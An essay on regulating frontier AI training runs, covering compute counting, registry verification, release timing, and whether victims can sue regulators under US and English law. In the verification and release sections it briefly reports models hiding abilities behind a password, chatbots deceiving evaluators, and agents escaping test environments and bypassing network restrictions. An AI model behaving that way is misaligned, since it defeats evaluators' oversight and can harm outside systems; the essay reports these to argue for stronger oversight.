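Compute thresholds are only useful if developers and regulators can agree on how to count. For the main training run of a language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per active parameter. The total is about six operations per active parameter for each token.

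Take a model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, just below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. The model would still fall short of McKernon and colleagues' separate thresholds for active parameters and training tokens.

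Whether the developer has to register therefore depends on whether the later training counts. New York's law counts it, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They argued in 2024 that later training usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run, and no more than about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from a small robotics model. In this example it uses 22%. They also objected that other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total. That is less of a problem if the law counts only the original developer's work.

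The example also shows how a filing made before training can be wrong without anyone lying. A developer that planned only 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would have forecast a total of 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. If early results were good and it continued to the full 2 × 10^25, it would cross the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. A registry of runs needs a rule for this, such as the two-week notice period in the EU's AI Act.

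Small differences in method can also matter. The formula is an approximation, and an undercount of about 10% would hide a main run that had just reached 10^26. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the details matter little while frontier runs are growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a rough filter, but a developer facing a fine would care about the details, and a regulator that had not published a method would find it harder to defend its figure.

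### What a regulator can verify

The developer supplies most of the facts in a registry. The regulator can compare them with other evidence, but each source helps with only some kinds of failure.

| Source | Failures it can help prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reports | Recording failures, if the developer checks the entry against its own records | Undeclared runs and false figures |
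| Cloud providers' records | Detection failures on rented chips | Runs on the developer's own chips, and how the model behaves |
| Chip and data-centre evidence | Detection failures at known sites | Hidden sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Evaluations of the model | Assessment failures, and refusals based on a mistaken view of the model | Hidden abilities, untested dangers, and a switch to another model after approval |

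A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily how efficiently they ran. By the figures given earlier, 10,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed for a year would perform about 10^26 operations. At 40% of that speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^25. The rental record would be the same in both cases, so the regulator could use it to identify runs to ask about, but would need the developer's technical records to determine the total number of operations.

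A developer could also split a run between providers so that no single rental looked large enough to report. *Certified Safe* suggests that providers verify their customers' identities and that customers get a licence for any training near the threshold. Officials could then add up the rentals, at least if they were all under the developer's own name.

When developers own their chips, officials need evidence from the data centres. The 2023 federal order, since revoked, required companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. *Certified Safe* called secret training a "shallow" problem partly because this reporting duty existed. Large data centres are still expensive and conspicuous, but the regulator would now need a new law to require the same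 reports.

Auditors could also check individual chips. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the developer's secrets. Inspectors would have to follow up late responses, since these could also come from chips serving ordinary customers. They would also need to know that a chip existed before they could test it.

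Evaluations test the model itself, such as whether it can find security flaws or gives dangerous advice. Failing a test can be strong evidence of danger, but passing one is weaker evidence of safety. *Certified Safe* reports that researchers have made models hide their abilities until someone enters a password, and that chatbots have deceived evaluators in some experiments. A developer could also win approval for one model and release another. The regulator can reduce these risks by testing the model directly, keeping some tests secret and checking the version in use. *Certified Safe* still rates unapproved deployment as a deep problem.

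Employees can expose fraud that inspectors miss. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, and gave regulators false explanations for the higher emissions on the road. In August 2015 an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators the truth. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, especially to uncover secret use of a model inside the company.

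More evidence gives the regulator more warnings to respond to and more secrets to protect. It does not prevent failures to respond or to maintain confidentiality, but the regulator will find it harder to claim it did not know of a problem.

### Why release may be too late

In 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, and one agent bypassed network restrictions during training. A registry that listed models only at release might have had no record of the ones involved. ARI would cover models that developers use internally, because it sees evidence that such models can reach dangerous capabilities before public release.

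McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, if its developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals its weights. They still chose release as the filing deadline because earlier filings would be less accurate, many models never reach the public, and release gives far more people the chance to misuse a model. In the longer term, they want regulators to see models during development. They note that US law requires new drugs to be registered before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture.

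The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for delaying the first filing. Accuracy is a poor reason to wait, because a developer can file a plan before training and correct it later. The burden on developers is a better objection, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most experiments. The first filing could also be short, perhaps listing only the planned compute, the site, the start date and an emergency contact.

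Even so, a form filed before training would not have stopped an agent from escaping. Somebody has to check the test environment before the agent runs in it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator approve safety measures before training and that developers be required to run risky experiments in protected environments. If an agent escaped anyway, its victims could ask whether officials had approved inadequate barriers.

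### Is compute a good enough measure?

A fixed compute threshold can miss models as capable as those it once covered, because small models improve quickly. *Certified Safe* counts this among the deep problems. According to the paper, the best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters did better than Gopher on a widely used test of knowledge.

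Defenders reply that the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Governments could also adjust it, as Heim and Koessler suggest. They might lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it as computing gets cheaper so that more small companies don't have to comply. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

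The reply is convincing for large general-purpose models, but less so for a small model designed for dangerous work, which would never be large enough to trigger the closer look. McKernon and colleagues' lower threshold of 10^23 operations for high-risk fields would catch some of these small models, if developers were honest about their training data. Belfield also concedes that his approach would be much less attractive if larger runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

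A compute threshold has an advantage for liability because it gives developers and victims fewer decisions to dispute than a test based on capabilities. Once the law fixes a method of counting compute, an official can apply the threshold without judging how dangerous a model is, and a court can check the arithmetic. A capability test might catch more of the dangerous models, but the regulator would have to judge the danger of every borderline model.

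### The danger of collecting secrets

A registry could become a target. McKernon and colleagues warn that its files might reveal where the hardware is, who has access to a model, and how the developer trained it. Test results could show criminals how to bypass a model's safeguards. Competitors could use the files to catch up, which might encourage developers to race and neglect safety.

The simplest way to protect a registry's data is to collect less of it. McKernon and colleagues would exclude any information the registry did not clearly need. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, which would prevent lawful disclosure but not theft by hackers.

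Developers' own computers may be no safer than the registry's. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A thief might therefore find it easier to attack a developer than a well-protected government office. But a break-in at the registry could expose every developer's secrets rather than just one company's.

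Certification makes the problem much worse, because the regulator needs the model's full design and access to the model itself. Officials could reduce the risk by testing models at the developer's site and taking away only their findings. That would leave fewer secrets on government computers, but the regulator would have to trust the developer's equipment and would have less evidence of its own if someone later challenged the certificate.

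## Can victims sue the regulator in the United States?

People harmed by an American regulator's mistake can sometimes sue for damages, but most claims fail before a court considers whether the officials were careless. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress and the state legislatures have consented to some claims, and the conditions differ a good deal among the federal government, California and New York.

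### Claims against a federal agency

If Congress created a federal regulator for training runs, as several of the proposals recommend, anyone it harmed would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act allows claims against the United States when a federal employee's "negligent or wrongful" act at work causes injury, death or loss of property. The claimant must show that a private person would be liable in the same circumstances under the law of the state where the act took place.

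The Act has many exceptions. The most important one for regulators protects the government from claims about a "discretionary function", even if an official abused the discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a two-step test for applying it in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy specified exactly what the official had to do, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it involved public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost. The exception covers only choices of that kind, because Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing policy through damages claims.

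Four years earlier, the exception had defeated the victims' claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). According to the LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*, an airliner caught fire in midair and landed safely, but many on board died of asphyxiation. The airline and survivors argued that the Federal Aviation Administration had carelessly certified the plane after only a spot check. The justices unanimously held that the government was immune because choosing to spot-check planes was a policy decision about how to use limited staff, and inspectors also made policy judgments when they decided how far to trust a manufacturer. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the victims had alleged only that the agency failed to check particular items.

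Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine in May 1979. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and releasing the batch that contained his dose. The government argued that the exception protected all regulatory activity, but the court unanimously disagreed. The law forbade the agency to license a vaccine before it received the manufacturer's test data, and the family alleged that the agency had done so. The exception did not bar that claim, although the family still had to prove it.

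The table compares the claims in these two cases with similar failures in a hypothetical federal scheme for certifying AI models.

| What the agency allegedly did | Does the exception bar the claim? | A similar failure with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only some items under a spot-check programme | Yes | Officials repeat a sample of the developer's tests and miss a dangerous fault |
| Issued a licence without the required test data | No | Officials certify a model before receiving results that the law requires |
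| Issued a licence without deciding whether the product met the standard, or after finding that it did not | No | Officials certify a model they know has failed a required test |
| Wrongly decided that the product met the standard | Only if the decision involved policy judgment | Officials misjudge whether a model's safeguards are adequate |
| Knowingly released an unsafe batch, against its own policy | No, if the policy left officials no choice | Officials ignore the agency's own rule to suspend any model that fails a repeat test |

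A wrong decision about whether a model met the standard may be the most common assessment failure, and *Berkovitz* did not settle how the discretionary function exception applies to it. The family said that officials only had to apply objective scientific standards, one of which compared the vaccine's effects on monkeys with those of a reference product. The government said that this took considerable policy judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court left the question to the trial court. Calculating whether an AI training run exceeded 10^26 operations looks like a technical task, so a claim about an arithmetic mistake would have a good chance of avoiding the exception. A decision that a model's remaining risks are acceptable would probably be protected.

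The test gives regulators a reason to keep their procedures vague. An agency can lose its immunity when an official breaks a strict internal rule, so it is safer from claims if it leaves everything to its officials' judgment. If Congress wanted victims to be able to sue, it would have to write specific steps for regulators to follow into the law.

Even if the exception does not apply, the claimant needs a basis for the claim in state law. Private companies do not run government registries, but the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that the government is immune whenever it does something only governments do. In 1955, for example, it allowed a claim that the Coast Guard had failed to keep a lighthouse's light working. A claimant might compare the regulator to a company that offers to check a machine for other people's safety and does it carelessly. The victims in *Varig* relied on a "Good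 Samaritan" rule in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the discretionary function exception.

### Strict liability and false information

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, victims cannot hold the government strictly liable, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Property owners in North Carolina said a sonic boom from military planes on a training mission had damaged their buildings. They could not show that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly. A lower court let their case continue on the theory that anyone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes, regardless of care. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, holding that the words "negligent or wrongful" in the Act exclude strict liability whatever state law provides.

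Justice Potter Stewart argued in dissent that state courts had long imposed strict liability when Congress passed the Act. He pointed out that a House committee had added "wrongful" to cover some acts that were not negligent. The majority relied instead on an earlier case about the explosion of two cargo ships at Texas City in 1947. The victims lost in court, but Congress later passed a law to compensate them. Congress would likewise need to pass a new law to make a federal regulator pay for harm from certified models without proof of fault.

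The Act also excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), home buyers had relied on a faulty federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. The exception could also bar a claim by a bank that bought an AI model because it trusted a federal certificate. It less clearly applies if intruders use the model to attack a hospital, because the hospital never relied on the certificate.

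Developers would also have difficulty suing. The Act excludes claims for libel, slander and interference with contract rights, so a developer might not recover for a sale it lost because a federal registry wrongly showed it as unregistered. The government is also immune when an employee takes due care in carrying out a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. Nobody could therefore recover under the Act for an official's decision that correctly applied a badly chosen compute threshold.

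### California's mandatory duties

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover state agencies. In California, public bodies are liable only where a statute makes them so. The most useful statute for victims is section 815.6 of the Government Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*, 2025). It applies when an enactment imposes a mandatory duty on a public body to protect people from a particular kind of injury. If the body fails to carry out that duty and the failure causes that injury, it is liable unless it proves that it used reasonable diligence.

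This rule lies between a duty of means and a duty of result. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, but the regulator has a defense that is easier to prove than *force majeure*. For a recording failure, the regulator might show that it had a sensible system for checking entries and that the mistake happened despite it.

Proving a mandatory duty is difficult. In *Haggis v. City of Los Angeles*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2000, Paul Haggis sought more than $3.5 million from the city for losses on his house, which stood on an unstable coastal bluff. City officials had found a landslide hazard there in 1966 and again in 1970. The city's code required them to file a certificate with the county recorder, but they never did. Haggis bought the property in 1991 without knowing about the problem. An earthquake caused landslides there in 1994, and the city then demolished his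 house.

The court agreed that the city had a mandatory duty to file the certificate. Deciding whether land is unstable takes judgment, but once officials had made that decision, they had to record it. Haggis still lost, because the court thought the certificate was mainly meant to push owners into repairing their land and that any warning to buyers was "incidental". Justice Stanley Mosk disagreed, arguing that the certificate put pressure on owners by warning buyers and lenders.

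Haggis's claim also failed under section 818.6, which protects public bodies from liability for failing to inspect other people's property for hazards, or for inspecting it carelessly. The majority treated recording the results as part of the inspection, reasoning that otherwise a city could avoid liability by never inspecting.

Two other immunities could protect a regulator. Section 818.4 covers decisions to grant, refuse, suspend or revoke licences, certificates and similar approvals. It applies only when officials have discretion, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Department of Motor Vehicles v. Superior Court* (1980). Section 818.8 covers misrepresentation by public employees, whether careless or deliberate. When an immunity conflicts with section 815.6, the immunity prevails.

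In *Zolin v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Court of Appeal held that the owner of two licensed traffic schools had no claim for damages after the state's motor vehicle department left them off the list that courts used to refer drivers. A judge had ordered the department to include the schools only weeks before the omission, and the owner claimed about six months of lost revenue. The court held that the department had to publish a complete and accurate list, but it rejected the damages claim because the list existed to help courts and drivers find licensed schools.

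The California Supreme Court later rejected part of this reasoning. It held that section 815.6 itself gives victims the right to sue, so they do not have to show that the legislature intended the law that created the duty to allow private claims. But it cited *Zolin*'s account of the list's purpose with approval. It also cited a 1973 case in which California failed in its duty to record that a court had dismissed criminal charges against a man, and police arrested him for not registering as a sex offender. He could rely on the duty because its purpose was to prevent that kind of injury.

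### New York's special duty rule

New York's rule is even less generous to victims of a bad registry. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, explained it in *McLean v City of New York* (2009), a case about an official list of childcare providers. Patricia Theroulde looked after children in her home, for which she had to register with the state but did not need a licence. During her first registration period, city officials confirmed two complaints about her home, one that her husband had dipped a child's hand into hot oatmeal and the other that a child had spent an hour and a half alone in a nearby shop.

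State law barred Theroulde from renewing her registration after such complaints unless an inspection found that her home complied with the law. The city's health department renewed it anyway, because it did not routinely check for complaints. Charlene McLean then asked the city for a list of providers. By her account, an employee assured her that nobody on the list had any complaints. McLean chose Theroulde, and her three-month-old daughter fell from a bed there and suffered a brain injury.

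The court assumed that city employees had been negligent and that their negligence had caused the injury. McLean still lost. A government agency carrying out a public function is liable for carelessness only if it owed the victim a special duty, beyond its duty to the public. There are three recognised ways to establish one:

- The agency broke a statutory duty that protects a particular class of people, and the statute allows them to sue.
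- The agency voluntarily took on a duty to the victim, who justifiably relied on it.
- The agency took control of a situation despite a known, blatant and dangerous safety violation.

McLean relied on the first two. The court found that the childcare law gave her no right to sue. The law was detailed and had its own penalties, but it did not provide for government liability. To prove a voluntary duty, McLean had to show that the city had undertaken, by promise or action, to do something for her in particular, that she had direct contact with the city, that officials knew inaction could lead to harm, and that she had justifiably relied on the undertaking. The court found that the phone call was routine and that answering her questions about a list was not such an undertaking.

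New York also distinguishes discretionary acts, which involve judgment, from ministerial acts, which only require an official to follow a rule. An agency can never be liable for discretionary acts, and it can be liable for ministerial acts only if it also owed the victim a special duty. McLean could therefore lose even though the court assumed that the officials' conduct was ministerial. In *Berkovitz*, breaking a clear rule was enough to defeat the federal exception.

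The court justified the rule by saying that too much liability might make governments withdraw protective services. A city that feared lawsuits might stop publishing a list of childcare providers, for example. But the rule leaves parents with little remedy if they trust a list that officials have failed to check. It can also undo a jury's award, as in *Lamot v City of New York*, where the New York Appellate Division reversed a $2 million verdict because the claimant had not shown a special duty.

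People in the government's custody are an exception. In *Weisbrod-Moore v. Cayuga County* (2025), a woman alleged that a foster parent had abused her for years after the county placed her in the home. The New York Court of Appeals held that the county owed her a duty of care because it had legal custody of her. It distinguished *McLean* because the child in that case had been in her mother's custody. Someone injured by an AI model could rarely use this exception.

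### A developer left off New York's list

Suppose a developer files a valid disclosure statement, but DIGIT accidentally omits the developer from the published list and a customer cancels a contract. Under Section 1428, the office "shall maintain and publish" the list, so it has no obvious discretion to leave out a developer that has filed. The omission is therefore probably a ministerial act, but the developer still has to establish a special duty.

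The RAISE Act itself is unlikely to give victims a basis for suing the regulator. Its list of developers seems intended to inform the public, much as the list in *Zolin* was intended to help courts and drivers. Section 1427 also provides that nothing in the Act creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article", though it is uncertain whether this covers claims about the office's own conduct.

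The bar can be read narrowly, to protect only developers, or broadly, to protect the office as well, since an office that fails to publish a complete list also violates the article. The wording supports the broad reading, but the context supports the narrow one, because the same section lists developers' violations and their penalties and mentions no violation by the office. The choice may make little practical difference, because a court that follows *McLean* would be reluctant to infer a right to sue the office under a detailed statute that does not provide one.

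The developer would have a better chance if it had reported the omission and an official had promised to correct the list by Friday. If the developer relied on that promise instead of giving its customer other proof of registration, the promise could create a special duty. Section 1427 limits only what the Act creates, so it should not bar a claim based on the promise. No court has ruled on this, and the developer would still have to persuade a judge that the promise was more than routine customer service.

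### An incident report that nobody reads

In the earlier example of the hospital and the unopened warning, the office had a duty to review the warning if it came from the developer. The hospital could argue that opening it was a ministerial act. The office could reply that deciding which of several hundred reports to read first takes judgment, and New York does not allow damages for discretionary acts. That reply would be weaker if the office had no system for choosing, or lost the report.

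Even so, the hospital would probably lose, because the office's duty to review reports protects the public at large. The result might be different if the hospital had called the office about the attack, an official had promised to alert the developer that day, and the hospital had kept its computers running because of the promise. The third route to a special duty seems less likely to work, because receiving a report does not give the office control over the developer's model.

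If the hospital sues the developer instead, section 1427 lets a large developer argue that another person or entity is responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. The developer might blame the office for ignoring its warning. That argument could help the developer defend itself, but it would not give the hospital any right to recover from the office.

A duty to read a report may not be enough to make a regulator liable, as a similar claim before the California Supreme Court shows. In *Guzman v. County of Monterey*, about 80 residents of a mobile home park sued over contaminated drinking water. The safe limit for fluoride was 2.0 milligrams per litre, but the operator's reports showed 7.6 in 1995, 8.5 in 1999 and 5.8 in 2002. The county received the reports but, according to the residents, did not review them until 2003.

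The lower court had held that the county's duties implied a duty to tell the operator to warn residents. The state supreme court reversed because California requires clear language to make a duty mandatory, and the regulations made the operator responsible for the warning. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the county's express duties could support a claim by themselves. An agency that had to review AI incident reports, but not to warn anyone or stop the model, could use the same argument. A federal regulator might be more exposed, because if federal law required it to review every report, ignoring one would probably fall outside the discretionary function exception.

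### An unfit verification organisation

Suppose that, under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency designates a verification organisation whose staff lack the skills to test AI models. The organisation gives a dangerous model a good report, the developer releases it, and someone is injured.

The victim would have trouble finding a mandatory duty. Criteria such as "sufficient technical expertise" and independence require judgment, and the law does not expressly require the agency to reject everyone who fails to meet them. If the agency considered the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, it would probably not be liable under section 815.6. Section 818.4 would be another obstacle, although the victim could argue that a designation is not an "authorization" because auditors can work without one.

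The victim would have a stronger claim if the agency designated the organisation without considering its independence at all. The victim would still have to show that the duty to consider independence exists to prevent injuries from AI models. SB 813 concerns experts in assessing the risks of AI, which supports the victim's view. The agency could answer that the duty's purpose is to identify competent auditors, and that any protection for the public is incidental, as it was in *Haggis*. The result is uncertain, and the victim would also have to prove causation.

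The form of the agency's rules will also matter. An agency policy can defeat the federal exception, but under section 815.6 the duty must come from an enactment, such as a statute or regulation. If the agency only posts its criteria on a website, its failure to follow them may not be enough to make it liable. A formal regulation that forbids designation until the agency has verified an applicant's finances would give victims a clearer duty to cite.

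The inspection immunity in section 818.6 fits less naturally here, because checking an auditor's qualifications is not obviously an inspection of property. Section 818.8 could matter more if the claimant is a developer that hired the organisation because of its official status, since the agency would argue that the developer is really complaining about misleading information.

Victims may do no better if the agency learns of the problem later and leaves the designation in place. SB 813 does not require suspension in any particular case. In *Quackenbush v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Court of Appeal held that the state's insurance commissioner had no mandatory duty to bar a lawbreaking title company from doing business or to warn the public about it.

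### Why the Constitution does not help

Federal law allows people to sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. But two Supreme Court decisions largely rule out a claim that the regulator deprived a victim of life, liberty or property by failing to protect them.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but they left the boy with him. The father later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the state may do to people, but does not generally require it to protect them from private violence. A state can owe such a duty to people it holds in custody. Some lower courts also allow claims when officials themselves create or increase the danger, but a regulator that merely overlooked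 a warning would not usually meet that test.

The plaintiff in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) had a stronger claim because a Colorado statute appeared to require police to enforce restraining orders like the one she had against her estranged husband. He took their three daughters and killed them, and the police did not act on her repeated requests for help. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutionally protected property interest in enforcement of the order, partly because police have traditionally had discretion even under laws that seem to require an arrest. The words "shall review" in New York's law are therefore unlikely to give the hospital a constitutional claim when an official ignores a report.

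## Can victims sue the regulator in Europe and the Commonwealth?

Victims of a regulator's mistake fare little better in most of Europe and the Commonwealth than in the United States. English, Canadian and New Zealand courts often hold that the regulator owed the victim no duty of care, so a claim can fail even when officials were plainly careless. French courts ask how serious the fault was, and German courts ask whether the official's duty was meant to protect the claimant. EU law combines versions of both tests.

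### England: making matters worse

English law generally treats a public body that causes harm as it would treat a private person, and private people seldom have to protect strangers. For example, someone who walks past a drowning man usually commits no wrong for which his family could sue. The UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to the police in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A public body that fails to protect someone is therefore usually not liable in negligence unless it carelessly made matters worse.

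A court held that the police owed no duty of care to Malcolm Tindall, a driver killed in a crash on black ice after officers had left the scene of an earlier accident there, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) reports. Before dawn one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid off the road on the ice. He waved at passing traffic to warn it and then rang the police. Three officers put out a "slow" sign and swept up debris, but after an ambulance took Kendall away, they picked up the sign and left. About 20 minutes later another car skidded on the same ice and hit Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers. The court described the officers' failure as "a serious dereliction of their public duty", even though it found no duty of care to Tindall.

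The test compares what happened with what would have happened if the public body had done nothing. If the police had never come, the ice would still have been there. The widow's best argument was that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had stayed away. The court accepted that a public body can make matters worse by displacing someone else's help, but the officers had no reason to know that Kendall had been warning traffic.

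Two older cases that the court discussed illustrate this comparison. In one, a public authority took 178 days to stop a flood through a broken sea wall, when a competent one would have taken 14. The landowners recovered nothing because the flood would have lasted at least as long without the authority's help. In the other, a fire brigade turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire destroyed the building. The brigade was liable because the building would have survived if the sprinklers had stayed on.

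A public body can, however, owe a duty to protect someone if it has assumed responsibility for that person's safety or controls whoever causes the harm. Having a statutory power to help the person is not enough to create this duty. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), a council had housed two children and their mother near neighbours who abused them, and the children said the council should have used its child protection powers. Human Rights Law Centre's *Local authorities could owe a duty of care to children needing care* (2019) explains that the children lost, but that the court left room for future claims where a council has assumed responsibility for a child.

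### A register of deposit-takers

The English-law case closest to an AI registry came from Hong Kong. A 1976 law required certain companies that took deposits from the public to register with a commissioner. The law set rules on their capital and the size of deposits, but otherwise deliberately limited the commissioner's supervision so that he would not be responsible for the companies, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's annual report for 1986-1987*. One registered company collapsed, and depositors who had lost their money claimed that its managers had run it fraudulently and that the commissioner should have known of the trouble and acted.

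The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, rejected the depositors' claim in *Yuen Kun-Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1987). The depositors' losses were a foreseeable result of carelessness by the commissioner, but the law also required a close and direct relationship between the commissioner and the depositors. The commissioner did not manage the company from day to day and had no special relationship with these depositors. Registration also did not amount to a warranty on which they could reasonably rely.

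This reasoning would protect the operator of a simple AI registry, who vouches for even less than the Hong Kong commissioner did. Victims who are physically injured might have a stronger claim. *Reassertion of the Old Approach to Duty in Negligence* (1987), a note in the *Malaya Law Review*, points out that the depositors had suffered purely economic loss, for which English courts are slow to recognise a duty. A patient injured when a hospital's computers fail would not have that problem, but she would still have to explain why the regulator should have protected her from the intruders.

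### Six failures under the English test

In most cases, victims would have no claim against a regulator that failed to detect a run or respond to a warning, because the regulator did not create the danger. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman told an emergency operator that her former partner had said he would return to kill her. The call handler gave the call too low a priority, and the man killed her before the police arrived. Five of the seven judges held that the police owed her no duty of care. In the earlier example of the unopened report, the hospital never contacted the regulator, so its claim would probably be weaker than the one in *Michael*.

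The victims of a leak might have a stronger claim. If the regulator required a developer to hand over its training methods and hackers stole them from a government server, the regulator would have created a danger that would not have existed if it had done nothing. It could reply that the developer's own computers were just as vulnerable, or that the thieves were to blame. Another obstacle is that the developer would be claiming for economic loss.

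A regulator can also cause harm by giving someone wrong information. In a 2018 case, a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have examined him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage, which prompt treatment would have avoided. The UK Supreme Court found that the hospital owed him a duty of care. An official who wrongly told a hospital that nobody had reported a fault in a medical AI model might owe a similar duty to the hospital's patients. If the mistake only costs a developer a sale, a claim is harder to win, although English courts have sometimes awarded compensation for losses caused by wrong entries in official registers.

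Assessment failures are the hardest to classify, because it is unclear what would count as the regulator doing nothing. Suppose the law forbids the release of any model without a certificate, and the regulator carelessly certifies a dangerous one. If doing nothing means not acting on the application, the regulator made matters worse, because the developer could not lawfully have released the model without the certificate. If it means having no certification scheme, the regulator merely failed to stop the release, because the developer could have released the model without permission.

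*Tindall* supports the first comparison to some extent, since the court looks at the activity that gave rise to the claim, which here is processing one application. A regulator would reply that *Yuen Kun-Yeu* also concerned a company that could not take deposits without registering, and the depositors' claim still failed. But they complained mainly about what the commissioner failed to do after registration, so the case does not settle whether a regulator is liable for a careless approval. A victim's claim would usually be weaker if the certificate were voluntary, because the developer could have released the model without it.

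A wrongful refusal is the regulator's own act, but it usually causes only economic loss. The developer would normally ask a court to overturn the refusal, since English law does not award damages merely because an official decision was unlawful.

### Bad faith and the Bank of England

Parliament has given financial regulators further protection. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Financial Conduct Authority and its staff are not liable in damages for anything they do or fail to do in carrying out the authority's functions, except in cases of bad faith or claims under the Human Rights Act. If Parliament copied this rule for an AI regulator, an ordinary negligence claim would fail even if it met the *Tindall* test.

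The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows how hard it is to prove bad faith. The Bank of England licensed BCCI to take deposits in 1980 and relied on Luxembourg's regulators to supervise it, although BCCI's main place of business was by then in the United Kingdom. Bank of England officials repeatedly warned colleagues that this arrangement was unsatisfactory. In June 1991 BCCI's auditors reported widespread fraud, and the Bank of England moved to close BCCI the following month.

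Depositors could not sue the Bank for negligence because it had an immunity like the FCA's, so they sued for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers deliberate abuse of power. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out its elements in *Three Rivers District Council v. Governor and Company of The Bank of England* (2001). An official must have acted, or failed to act, unlawfully and in bad faith while exercising public power, and must have caused the claimant's loss. The claimant must also have a sufficient interest in the matter to sue.

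Claimants can prove bad faith by showing that the official meant to harm them, or knew that the conduct was unlawful and would probably harm them. They can also show that the official knew the conduct was unlawful and carried a serious risk of loss, and deliberately ignored that risk. Carelessly failing to notice the risk is not enough.

The House of Lords voted three to two to let the BCCI case go to trial. The Bank of England's *House of Lords Judgment on BCCI* (2001) stressed that the judges had not decided whether the Bank had done anything wrong. The trial began in 2004. BCCI's liquidators abandoned the claim in November 2005, more than 12 years after it started.

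An AI regulator would rarely commit misfeasance. If an official left a warning unopened because the office was busy, the hospital would have no misfeasance claim. It might have one if an official read the warning, knew that the law required action within a day, realised that hospitals were in serious danger and hid the file to spare the developer embarrassment. The hospital would need internal emails or a witness to prove all this, so records of what officials read, and when, would be valuable evidence.

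### The "serious fault" proposal

In 2008 the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, proposed an intermediate standard under which claimants would have had to prove "serious fault", roughly conduct far below what could be expected in the circumstances. Percival (2019), who managed the commission's public law team at the time, describes the proposal in *The challenge of public law law reform*.

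The proposal would have let courts award damages in judicial review, the procedure for challenging unlawful official decisions. It would also have let them hear more kinds of negligence claims about "truly public" activities, by replacing the duty of care with a new test. But claimants would have had to prove serious fault instead of ordinary carelessness, and show that the law in question was meant to benefit people like them.

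The commission estimated the effect by studying the 121 successful judicial reviews heard in 2007. It concluded that 18 of them, or 15%, involved serious fault. This suggests that courts would not have awarded damages in most cases, but it doesn't show how much the awards would have cost. The commission tried to get figures on the compensation public bodies already paid, but found that nobody had reliable ones.

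Critics worried that officials would become defensive if they feared being sued. The commission asked Alex Marsh, a professor of social policy, to review the mainly British and American research on this question. He found that greater liability could make officials defensive or improve their work, depending on the kind of public body.

The government was, in Percival's words, "wholly and implacably negative" about the proposals. Many academics thought the existing law did not need reform, or found the proposals unworkable and "unpleasantly continental in flavour". Lord Hoffmann, a former senior judge, called the new liability "an absolutely terrible idea", according to Counsel's *Hoffmann wants public body proposal dropped* (2009). The Law Commission ended this part of the project in May 2010, according to its *Administrative Redress* page.

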